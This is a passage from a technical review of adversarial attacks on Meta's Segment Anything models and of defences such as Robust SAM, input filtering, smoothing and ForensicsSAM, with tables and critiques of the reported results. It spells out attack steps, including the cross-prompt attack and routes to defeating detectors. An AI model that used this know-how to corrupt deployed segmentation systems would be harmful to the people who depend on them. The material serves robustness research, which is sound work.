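Robust SAM, the defence by Long and colleagues, trains part of SAM's image encoder on adversarial images, changing only 512 of about 93.7 million parameters. It clearly helps against attacks computed on the original SAM, but a later test on SAM 2 suggests it helps much less when the attacker targets the tuned model.

### The attack that supplies the training images

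Long and colleagues designed the cross-prompt attack (CPA) alongside the defence. To ruin the masks for points and boxes at once, it looks for features that the decoder needs for both kinds of prompt. SAM's image features have 256 channels, one for each of the numbers stored at every grid position. The attack has four steps:

1. Set one channel to zero, run the decoder with a point and with a box, and record how much each mask deteriorates. Repeat this for every channel.
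2. Rank the channels by the damage, separately for points and boxes.
3. Keep the channels near the top of both rankings. With the default setting, at most five remain.
4. Change the image so that these channels move towards the negative of their clean values.

The ranking takes about 512 runs of the small decoder, which together cost at most about as much as five encoder runs.

With $S$ for the chosen channels and $\phi_k$ for channel $k$ of the image features, the goal of the last step is in outline

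$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{k\in S}\big\|\phi_k(x+\delta)+\phi_k(x)\big\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The sum is zero when every chosen channel has exactly reversed its sign. To reduce the sum, the attacker has to step against the gradient, but the update rule in the paper adds the gradient's sign. Following this rule would strengthen the features that the attack is meant to reverse. The attack's success rates suggest that the experiments used the correct sign and only the formula is wrong.

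An attack succeeds here if the IoU is below 0.5 for both prompts. One of the paper's figure captions has "either" instead of "both", but the very low rates for the point attack make sense only if both masks must fail. The table gives the success rates in per cent after 20 steps, first at a budget of 8/255 and then at 16/255.

| Attack | SAM, COCO | SAM, VOC | SAM, SA-1B | SAM 2, COCO | SAM 2, VOC | SAM 2, SA-1B |
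|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the point's mask | 2.8 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 8.3 | 2.5 / 3.3 | 0.3 / 5.9 | 0.5 / 3.1 | 0.2 / 0.3 |
| On the box's mask | 12.8 / 35.7 | 19.1 / 44.4 | 33.4 / 44.5 | 6.6 / 18.5 | 9.8 / 20.0 | 13.2 / 21.5 |
| CPA | 15.7 / 60.2 | 30.3 / 62.9 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 8.5 / 32.8 | 18.7 / 34.4 | 19.1 / 36.9 |

CPA has a large lead at 16/255, which is twice the usual budget. At 8/255 it beats the box attack by only about three points when the target is SAM on COCO or SA-1B. The comparison also omits two obvious baselines: PGD on the masks from the point and box prompts together, and Croce and Hein's attack on all the features.

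Gebremedhin and colleagues later found CPA to be a fairly weak attack on video. They adapted it to the largest SAM 2.1 model and attacked the first frame at 4/255, which reduced J&F to 52.46%, compared with 46.57% for SegPGD and 19.56% for their own DistractAttack. Training a defence on CPA images therefore leaves out the strongest attacks available.

### What 512 numbers can change

SAM's encoder ends with two convolutions, which turn the output of its transformer layers into the 256-channel features. Robust SAM tunes only these convolutions, and only in a restricted way. It lays out the weights of a convolution as a matrix $W$ and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a product of three:

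$$W=UPV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are patterns of input values, and the columns of $U$ are the output patterns that they produce. $P$ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal, each of which sets how strongly the convolution amplifies one of the input patterns. Robust SAM freezes $U$ and $V$ and trains $P$.

A two-by-two example shows how much freedom this leaves. The matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

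has singular values 3 and 1. It amplifies the pattern (1, 1) by 3 and the pattern (1, −1) by 1. With new singular values $a$ and $b$, it becomes

$$W'=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}a+b&a-b\\a-b&a+b\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a clean image gives the input (1, 1), so the output is (3, 3). A perturbation that adds (0.5, −0.5) changes the output to (3.5, 2.5). Lowering the second singular value from 1 to 0.2 brings the attacked output to (3.1, 2.9) and leaves the clean output unchanged. The defence works well here because the perturbation contains a pattern that the clean image does not.

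If the perturbation instead reverses the input to (−1, −1), the attacked output is (−$a$, −$a$) and the clean output is ($a$, $a$), so no value of $a$ corrects the first without spoiling the second. Lowering $b$ also weakens the pattern (1, −1) in clean images, and in some of them that pattern is necessary to distinguish an object from its surroundings. Since the two diagonal entries of $W'$ are always equal, tuning can't make the matrix treat the two inputs differently.

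Li and colleagues (the group behind RobustMedSAM, not ASAM) later used the same technique on medical images. They give the number of singular values in a convolution as

$$r=\min\big(C_{\text{out}},\,C_{\text{in}}k^2\big)$$

Here $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels, and $k$ is the width of the filter. In SAM's ViT-B version, one convolution turns 768 channels into 256 with $k=1$, and the other turns 256 into 256 with $k=3$. Each has 256 singular values, for a total of 512. Together they have about 786,000 weights. Long and colleagues put the convolutional weights at 600,000, which is about the number in the larger convolution alone.

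SAM normalises the features after each of these convolutions, so multiplying all of a layer's singular values by the same factor has almost no effect. Training can usefully change only their relative sizes.

### How the tuning works

The training objective has the general form

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{seg}}\big(f_P(x_{\text{adv}},\,p),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $f_P$ is SAM with the singular values $P$, $p$ is the prompt, and $L_{\text{seg}}$ is a loss that compares SAM's mask with the true mask $y$. Unlike full adversarial training, it has no inner maximum. The adversarial image $x_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a stored collection and stays the same while $P$ changes.

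Long and colleagues sampled 2,000 images from SA-1B, PASCAL VOC, COCO and the video dataset DAVIS, each with the true mask of one object. They used 70% of the VOC images (at most 1,400) for tuning, making 500 passes through them, and tested on the remaining VOC images and the other datasets.

Long and colleagues report that the method processes 11.5 images per second, compared with 5.2 for LoRA and 3.3 for training all the weights. The speedup is much smaller than the reduction in trained weights because every image still passes through the whole encoder. But the tuned convolutions come last, so the training gradient can stop there without continuing back through the transformer layers.

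### Scores under attack

The comparison includes four other ways of tuning SAM on adversarial images. MedSAM trains nearly all the weights, SAM-Adapter trains only adapters, SAM-LoRA trains only LoRA corrections, and SAM-COBOT coordinates small adjustments across the encoder's blocks. Each table cell gives the mIoU in per cent under the point attack, the box attack and CPA, in that order. The stated budget is 16/255.

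| Method | Trained weights | VOC | COCO | SA-1B | DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.5 / 16.9 / 6.4 | 26.9 / 11.7 / 5.9 | 23.7 / 17.2 / 8.1 | 30.1 / 18.3 / 7.5 |
| MedSAM | 93.7 million | 24.3 / 22.1 / 8.7 | 27.1 / 13.2 / 9.4 | 24.0 / 19.5 / 11.8 | 26.7 / 23.5 / 10.2 |
| SAM-Adapter | 351,500 | 34.4 / 27.1 / 25.3 | 38.0 / 22.3 / 18.1 | 38.1 / 27.5 / 16.9 | 36.5 / 29.4 / 28.7 |
| SAM-LoRA | 144,000 | 44.0 / 32.8 / 27.0 | 45.1 / 33.9 / 28.1 | 57.5 / 44.3 / 31.9 | 45.3 / 33.6 / 29.3 |
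| SAM-COBOT | 1,300 | 46.3 / 31.1 / 30.4 | 41.2 / 30.2 / 23.8 | 58.7 / 40.9 / 34.8 | 48.9 / 32.1 / 33.7 |
| Robust SAM | 512 | 50.8 / 39.5 / 35.0 | 47.1 / 37.2 / 29.6 | 52.2 / 41.5 / 36.0 | 52.7 / 40.2 / 37.9 |

Long and colleagues claim in their abstract that mIoU improves by at least 15%. They must mean percentage points, since even the smallest relative gain in the table is 72%. But 15 points understates the improvement, since the smallest gain is 20.2 points, on COCO under the point attack, and the average is about 25.

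Much of this gain comes from tuning on adversarial images rather than from the choice of singular values. SAM-LoRA achieves most of the same gain, and Robust SAM leads it by about four points on average, but by only 1.5 to 3.3 points on COCO. On SA-1B, SAM-LoRA does better than Robust SAM against the point and box attacks, and SAM-COBOT scores highest against the point attack.

LoRA might also do better with other settings. Its 144,000 weights are about the number needed for rank-4 corrections to two matrices in each of the encoder's 12 layers, which suggests that the test used rank 4. Lee and colleagues found with GaRA-SAM that the best rank depends on the kind of corruption, so a test at a single rank can't establish that tuning singular values is better than LoRA in general.

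Long and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on which weights are tuned rather than how many, and they attribute MedSAM's poor results to overfitting. But their experiment puts methods that train many weights at a disadvantage, because a network with 94 million trainable weights can memorise a small, fixed set of attacked images, while tuning 512 singular values leaves little room for that. If every method used the stated learning rate of 0.001, the rate alone could also have damaged a SAM with all its weights being trained. Research on classifiers, with new adversarial images generated during training, suggests that tuning all the weights works better. *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness* (2026), the journal version of the HyperAT paper, describes adversarially tuned LoRA as still less accurate than full adversarial fine-tuning. The result for Robust SAM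 is therefore good evidence for tuning few weights when the adversarial images are few and fixed, but not in general.

### Scores on clean images

The next table gives the mIoU in per cent on clean images, with a separate row for each kind of prompt.

| Images and prompt | No tuning | MedSAM | SAM-Adapter | SAM-LoRA | SAM-COBOT | Robust SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, point | 53.5 | 23.4 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 71.3 |
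| VOC, box | 87.1 | 38.2 | 57.9 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 80.9 |
| COCO, point | 38.1 | 6.1 | 39.5 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| COCO, box | 78.8 | 11.5 | 32.6 | 49.4 | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| SA-1B, point | 32.0 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 19.7 | 28.7 |
| SA-1B, box | 94.0 | 8.6 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 74.0 |

Robust SAM keeps far more of SAM's accuracy on unattacked images than its rivals do, and this is a stronger argument for the method than its lead under attack. Even so, users who prompt with boxes would get clearly worse masks from it than from the original SAM. Long and colleagues illustrate the loss with a drop of 6.2 points for box prompts on VOC, the dataset they tuned on, but the drop is 14.6 points on COCO and 20 points on SA-1B.

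With a point prompt, scores on clean images rose by about 17 points on VOC and COCO. VOC's masks cover whole objects, so the tuning probably trained SAM to segment the whole object at a click instead of one of its parts. COCO includes VOC's 20 kinds of object and benefits in the same way. The score for point prompts fell on SA-1B, which also has masks for parts of objects. Every method except MedSAM shows this pattern. The same preference for whole objects may have raised the scores on attacked images, so some of the 20 to 30 points gained there may not reflect robustness. Tuning the same singular values on clean VOC images and then attacking the result could settle this.

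Long and colleagues do not separate the attacked scores by prompt type, which makes them hard to compare with the clean scores. Under the point attack on SA-1B, SAM-LoRA scores 57.5%, while its clean scores are 15.6% with point prompts and 58.0% with box prompts. If 57.5% is an average over both prompt types, the model does much better on attacked images than on clean ones. If it is for boxes only, the attack has hardly any effect on the tuned model.

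Neither the success rates nor the mIoU figures show how much an attack still reduces a defended SAM's accuracy when the user draws a box, and the two seem inconsistent. On COCO, CPA failed in 39.8% of cases, and in each of these at least one of the two masks kept an IoU of 0.5 or more. The mIoU averaged over both prompts should then be at least 9.9%, but the reported figure is 5.9%. The tables for the two measures may use different reference masks or prompts.

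Li and colleagues observed an even larger loss of clean accuracy when they tuned singular values to handle degraded medical images. Their model, RobustMedSAM, combines the image encoder from MedSAM with the decoder from Chen and colleagues' RobustSAM. With the encoder frozen, its Dice score was 0.620 on clean images and 0.719 on degraded ones. When they also tuned the singular values of the convolution at the end of the encoder, the clean score fell to 0.470 and the degraded score to 0.710. On six new datasets, the average score on degraded images fell from 0.493 to 0.427. Tuning helped in a few cases, such as noisy images from the microscopy dataset BriFiSeg, but Li and colleagues recommend leaving the encoder frozen.

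The drop in performance on clean images may come from the training data. RobustMedSAM's segmentation loss uses only the degraded images, and the tuned version scores much better on those than on clean ones. Robust SAM likewise tunes on adversarial images. Adding clean images to the training set would be a simple way to reduce the drop, without more trainable weights.

### Attacks on the tuned model

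Robust SAM's published scores come from a fixed set of adversarial images, and Long and colleagues report no attack recomputed against the tuned weights. The scores therefore measure how well attacks on the public SAM transfer to Robust SAM. An attacker who can read the tuned weights could do at least as much damage, and probably more. The defence does not hide gradients, so PGD and CPA would both run on it unchanged.

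The attacks in the test are also similar to those used in training. If CPA supplied all the training images, the point and box attacks are new to the model, but they use the same budget and number of steps. The paper describes the training data only as adversarial examples from VOC, so it may have included these attacks as well. The tests include no universal pattern and no attack that distorts all the features. The lack of a feature attack matters because Robust SAM, like ASAM, leaves every transformer layer as Meta released it, so only the rescaled convolutions and the decoder can limit damage done in those layers.

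Gebremedhin and colleagues ran the only published test of this kind of defence against a recomputed attack. They tuned the singular values of the convolutional weights in the last encoder block of the largest SAM 2.1. The training images came from CPA attacks on 5,000 videos from SA-V, the dataset behind SAM 2. They then ran DistractAttack against the tuned model with full access to its weights. The table gives the tracking quality, measured as the average overlap between the box around SAM 2.1's mask and the true box, with a maximum of 1.

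| Model and attack | Same pattern on every frame, ε = 8/255 | First frame only, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no attack | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.420 | 0.076 |
| Tuned singular values, attacked | 0.515 | 0.129 |

The defence recovered about 23% of the lost quality when the attack altered every frame, and 7% when it altered only the first. In the first-frame test, the share of target-visible frames with an empty mask fell from 65.73% to 54.45%, and the share with a mask that missed the target entirely fell from 9.28% to 3.45%. SAM 2.1's mask therefore overlapped the target on 42% of these frames instead of 25%, but the low tracking quality means the overlap was usually poor. Combining the tuned singular values with a second defence, which gives less weight to uncertain memories, raised the scores only to 0.532 and 0.133.

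This test is much harder than the original, but it isn't a replication, because the model has a different encoder and the task is tracking. DistractAttack was both new to the defence and recomputed against it, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more. Gebremedhin and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of attack, with a matching budget, which favours the defence. They don't report how either model performs on clean video, so we don't know whether these modest gains came with worse performance there.

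No one seems to have published an attack recomputed against the original Robust SAM, although doing so would take little work. Later defences that tune a small part of a SAM model are also rare. For SAM 3, the closest example is the version with fine-tuned output heads that Wang and colleagues tested against their universal pattern. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* cites Robust SAM as earlier work on attacks but tests no tuned version of SAM 3.

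## Input filtering, detection and other inexpensive defences

Some defences need much less work than adversarial tuning because they leave almost all of SAM unchanged. They process the image first, combine or remove prompts, discard suspicious masks, or change a small part of the network. Most of the evidence about them comes from short trials in papers that introduce a new attack. Researchers trying to show that their attack is strong have little reason to choose a good defence or tune it carefully, so a defence's failure in these trials is weak evidence against the general approach.

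### Changing the image

Zhou and colleagues, who designed DarkSAM, argue that changing SAM's weights could damage what it has learned, so a defence should process the input instead. They tried changing the contrast and brightness of attacked images, and the attack still worked. There was little reason to expect otherwise. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from the image's mean $m$ by a factor $a$, so for an attacked image

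$$c(x+\delta)\approx m+a\,(x+\delta-m)=c(x)+a\,\delta$$

A contrast change scales the perturbation $\delta$ and the photograph's contrast by the same factor, so the perturbation stays just as strong relative to the photograph. A brightness change adds about the same amount to every pixel and leaves $\delta$ unchanged, except where pixel values are clipped.

The trials for UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS used two other operations. Spatter covers parts of the picture with simulated splashes, and saturate changes the strength of the colours. Both imitate damage to an image and do not repair it. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* reports that as the severity rose from 0 to 5, the mIoU of SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 on clean images fell from about 70% to 40%, while the mIoU under AdvPCS stayed below 15%. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with UAP-SAM2 on DAVIS. Both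 papers cite pixel deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes noise, but neither tests it.

These three trials are also not independent, because Ziqi Zhou, Yufei Song and Shengshan Hu worked on all three papers. None of the papers reports testing compression, added noise or blur. Wang and colleagues left such filters out of their own defence trials on SAM 3 because they can lower accuracy on clean images so much that the result means little.

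JPEG compression is an obvious candidate because it discards fine detail. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that it often undid small FGSM perturbations of a classifier's input images, but not larger ones. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression leaves too much of the perturbation. It also reports that compression was inadequate against universal perturbations.

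*ForensicsSAM* has the best test of simple filters on models built on SAM. It tests models that outline forged regions in photographs against BSR, one of the older transfer attacks that Xia and colleagues compared with UMI-GRAT. The attack is computed on the public SAM at 8/255. The table gives the F1 score, which measures agreement with the true region and has a maximum of 1.

| Condition | AutoSAM | SAFIRE | FakeShield |
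|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.284 |
| Attack, JPEG at quality 75 | 0.334 | 0.364 | 0.379 |
| Attack, added noise | 0.296 | 0.381 | 0.370 |
| Attack, blur | 0.465 | 0.344 | 0.448 |
| Attack, resizing to 70% | 0.336 | 0.362 | 0.314 |

Blur recovered more than half of what AutoSAM and FakeShield had lost, but SAFIRE's score fell slightly. At 12/255, blur still recovered 44% of AutoSAM's loss and 51% of FakeShield's.

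Blur might work better for ordinary segmentation than for finding forged regions. A forged region may differ from its surroundings only in faint traces that blur destroys, whereas the outline of a dog survives. Huang and colleagues found that most kinds of ordinary image corruption lowered SAM's mIoU only moderately. But an adaptive attack could use coarser patterns that survive the blur, and Malik and colleagues found that such patterns can do a lot of damage on medical scans. In 2024, Shen and colleagues, who attacked regions of an image, suggested input transformations as a defence for SAM but left the testing to later work. No one seems to have tested blur on SAM itself, with or without an adaptive attack.

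### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification is a more elaborate filter. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to the attacked image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The noise has to be strong enough to mask $\delta$ but weak enough to leave the scene recognisable. Because the diffusion model was trained on natural images, it should remove what is left of the perturbation along with the noise.

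Adaptive attacks can break this defence. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), they compute the gradient through the entire denoising chain, one segment at a time to save memory.

No one seems to have published a purification method for SAM. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) notes that existing methods focus mainly on classification, and the newer *AMRM-Pure* (2026) was also tested only on classification datasets. Segmentation is harder because small changes to edges matter. If the diffusion model shifts the edge of a dog by a few pixels, a classifier will still output "dog", but SAM's mask will move with the edge. A diffusion model trained on photographs might also distort CT scans or microscope images. Purification needs no changes to SAM, but it runs a second large network, often many times, for every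 image.

### Smoothing with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing can prove that small perturbations won't change a result. It runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) applies this to conventional segmentation models by holding a vote for each pixel. If at least a share $\tau$ of the votes would go to one label, that label can't change under any perturbation with

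$$\|\delta\|_2\le R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The vote uses a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds at a chosen statistical confidence level. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains that the method gives no answer for pixels without enough agreement. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with diffusion models.

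All three methods predict class labels, and no one seems to have applied smoothing to SAM. In principle, SAM could segment many noisy copies of an image, and a majority vote across the masks could decide whether each pixel belongs to the object. But SAM might segment a person's shirt in some copies and the whole person in others, which would leave many pixels undecided.

The guaranteed radius would also be far too small to cover the attacks on SAM. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius $R$ is about 0.17. A perturbation that changes all $n$ values of an image by $\varepsilon$ has length $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. For an input of SAM's size and a budget of 8/255, this length is 55.6, about 330 times the radius. The guarantee would cover a change of 1/255 in only about 1,850 of the image's three million values. Smoothing might still weaken larger attacks, though without a guarantee, but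 every noisy copy needs another run of the image encoder.

### Combining or removing prompts

*Attack for Defense* protects SAM against bad point prompts but not against altered pixels. An attack agent changes a good set of points so that SAM's mask gets worse, and a defence agent then removes the harmful points. In the paper's tests, the defence clearly improved the masks. It also helped when a program chose the points using a reference image and some of them were misleading.

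Wang and colleagues tried combining prompts as a defence for SAM 3. For a phrase such as "dog", they also asked for "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog". They merged the resulting masks and kept an object if its average score across the matching results passed the usual cut-off of 0.5. The table compares this with their other defence for images, which tunes SAM 3's output heads. Scores are average precision (AP) and cgF1 in per cent, with the attacked scores measured under UCD.

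| Defence | AP, clean | AP, attacked | cgF1, clean | cgF1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 | 50.32 | 20.49 |
| Four phrases | 16.55 | 2.03 | 12.81 | 4.53 |
| Tuned output heads | 60.62 | 20.84 | 48.90 | 17.21 |

Using four phrases reduced the drop in AP from 40.7 points to 14.5, but only because SAM 3 then missed most objects even on clean images. Its AP under attack was also much lower than with no defence. A model that never returned a mask would show no drop, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of a defence.

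The averaging rule may be part of the problem. An object that scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the other phrases has an average of 0.45, so it disappears. The added phrases are also less natural than the short noun phrases that SAM 3 is designed for. Real synonyms and a rule that kept the highest score might preserve more objects, though they would probably not stop UCD, which damages image features that all phrases share. Extra points have the same limitation and helped only modestly in the AdvPCS tests.

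### Filtering the masks in a video

Wang and colleagues also tried to filter out unstable masks in videos. Their filter keeps a tracked object in frame $i$ only if

$$\operatorname{median}(s_{i-w+1},\dots,s_i)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{IoU}(M_i,\,M_{i-1})\ge\tau_{\text{temp}}$$

The object's recent scores $s$ must therefore be high enough, and its mask $M_i$ must overlap enough with the last accepted one. The test used 15-frame clips. UCD's pattern covered the first 1, 7 or 14 frames, and the table gives the average precision, in per cent, on the clean frames that followed.

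| Attacked frames | No filter: clean video | No filter: attacked | Filter: clean video | Filter: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 31.44 | 28.90 |
| 7 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 31.41 | 30.86 |
| 14 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 38.32 | 37.21 |

The filter again reduced the drop caused by the attack, but it also made the results worse. In every row, SAM 3 did better under attack without the filter than on clean video with it. A filter of this kind can only delete masks, so it can't bring back an object that the attack has erased. It might be more useful against an attack that moves the mask to another object, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

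### Changing a small part of the network

Wang and colleagues froze SAM 3's image and text encoders and trained only the output heads that score candidates and decide whether the concept is present. The training data included clean photographs and photographs with UCD's pattern. It also included phrases for absent objects, so that the model couldn't succeed simply by raising every score.

This defence reduced clean accuracy only slightly, but it recovered just 2.1 of the 40.7 points of AP lost to the attack. The tuned model also scored slightly lower than the original on cgF1 under attack. Both results came despite training on the same pattern used in the test. The likely reason is that the image encoder was frozen, so the tuned heads received features that the pattern had already damaged. More training might have helped, but a universal pattern is unusually easy to defend against. A defender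 who knows the pattern could subtract it from the image, although this would not help against a new pattern.

Pruning, which removes a share of the network's weights, was even less useful. Zhou and colleagues removed up to 90% of the weights from SAM 2. At 40%, the mIoU on clean images had already fallen significantly, while the score under UAP-SAM2 hardly changed. In the AdvPCS trial on DAVIS, removing 60% of the weights lowered the clean mIoU from about 70% to below 5%, and the attacked score stayed near zero. People normally prune networks to make them smaller, and neither paper gives a strong reason to expect pruning to remove adversarial behaviour.

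### ForensicsSAM: detecting an attack and correcting the features

*ForensicsSAM* takes a more promising approach, correcting the features only when a detector finds signs of an attack. The underlying model decides whether a photograph is real or forged and outlines any forged region, such as an object pasted from another picture. It uses SAM's ViT-H encoder and takes no prompts.

As in Xia and colleagues' work, the attacker has the public SAM but not the forgery model or its training data.

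ForensicsSAM adds two sets of LoRA corrections to the frozen encoder. One set, the forgery experts, is always active and helps the encoder notice traces of editing. The other set, the adversary experts, is active only during an attack. For a layer with original weights $W$ and input $v$, the output is

$$z=Wv+B_fA_fv+G\,B_aA_av$$

The second term is the forgery correction and the third is the adversary correction. The gate $G$ is 1 if the detector's score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The adversary experts are only in the encoder's four global attention layers and the layers directly after them, because the perturbation disturbs attention across the whole image.

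The detector is a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and its input is the image itself rather than SAM's features. It learns to separate clean images from attacked ones, with an extra loss that groups images of the same kind together.

To train the adversary experts, the researchers compared an attacked image's features $F_i^a$ with those of its clean original, $F_i^c$, at five places in the encoder:

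$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big(\|F_i^a-F_i^c\|_2^2+1-\cos(F_i^a,\,F_i^c)\Big)$$

This loss needs no prompts or ground-truth masks. All the adversarial training images came from one attack, MI-FGSM, with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Training the detector and the adversary experts took about 58 A100 GPU-hours, about half as many as the earlier step of adapting SAM to forgeries.

The next table gives the average F1 score over ten datasets. For each budget, it shows the lowest score under four attacks: MI-FGSM, PGN, BSR and UMI-GRAT.

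| Model | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSAM | 0.626 | 0.246 | 0.244 |
| SAFIRE | 0.572 | 0.353 | 0.316 |
| FakeShield | 0.587 | 0.261 | 0.260 |
| ForensicsSAM | 0.753 | 0.648 | 0.630 |

ForensicsSAM keeps at least 84% of its clean score under attack, mostly because of its adversary experts. They raised the score under attack from 0.246 to 0.660, recovering about 82% of the loss. They also did far better than the simple filters. Under BSR at 8/255, the unprotected version of ForensicsSAM scored 0.259. Blur raised this to 0.424, and the adversary experts raised it to 0.653.

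The protection had no measurable effect on the F1 score for clean images. The detector classified 99.8% of them correctly, so the adversary experts almost always stayed off.

The model's accuracy in telling real photographs from forged ones is harder to interpret. It was 81.7% on clean images and 100% on attacked ones, but an attack shouldn't make this task easier. Most likely, the attacked test images were all forged and the protected model labels any attacked image as forged. If so, someone could discredit a genuine photograph by adding a perturbation to it.

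### Attacks on the detector

The whole defence depends on the detector, because when it misses an attack the features stay uncorrected. If it catches a share $q$ of the attacked images, the expected F1 score is roughly

$$0.660\,q+0.246\,(1-q)$$

This is 0.66 at the measured detection rate of nearly 100%, but an attacker who fooled the detector half the time would lower it to about 0.45.

A test of this risk added noise to images that already carried an attack. The noise was designed to disrupt the public ResNet-18 from which the detector had been trained. The detector still recognised 99.9% of the attacked images, and the F1 score was 0.649. But this was a transfer attack, made without the trained detector's weights. An adaptive attack using those weights would probably do better, because the detector was not trained to resist attacks on itself.

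The four test attacks are also fairly similar. All use gradients to distort the same encoder's features, with budgets of 8/255 or more. Croce and Hein caused most of their damage to SAM with a budget of only 1/255, which is smaller than any in the detector's training. The detector paper doesn't test universal patterns, attacks this faint, or attacked images compressed before uploading.

### From forged regions to any object

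Much of ForensicsSAM's design would work for general segmentation. The training loss compares only features, so a developer could train the adversary experts on ordinary photographs and keep SAM's prompt encoder and decoder. When the gate is closed, SAM would produce exactly its original masks, so only false alarms would reduce clean accuracy. Robust SAM has no such gate, which is one reason it loses so much accuracy with box prompts on clean images.

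ForensicsSAM's tests assume that its added weights are secret. If the developer published the protected model, anyone could download its detector and adversary experts and attack them directly. The defence is much better suited to a company that runs its own model behind a website.

The detector was trained on about 15,000 photographs from two forgery datasets and tested on other photographs, but people also use SAM on ultrasound scans, satellite pictures and microscope images. The detector might mistake the natural texture of these images for an attack and switch on corrections they don't need.

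The forgery scores don't show how precise SAM's masks would be after correction, either, because ForensicsSAM's decoder was retrained for a single fixed task, whereas SAM has to find the right object from a click. Testing this would require measuring the masks separately for point and box prompts. On video, the detector would have to be especially reliable on the first frame, because an attack on that frame alone can spoil the segmentation of the rest of the clip.
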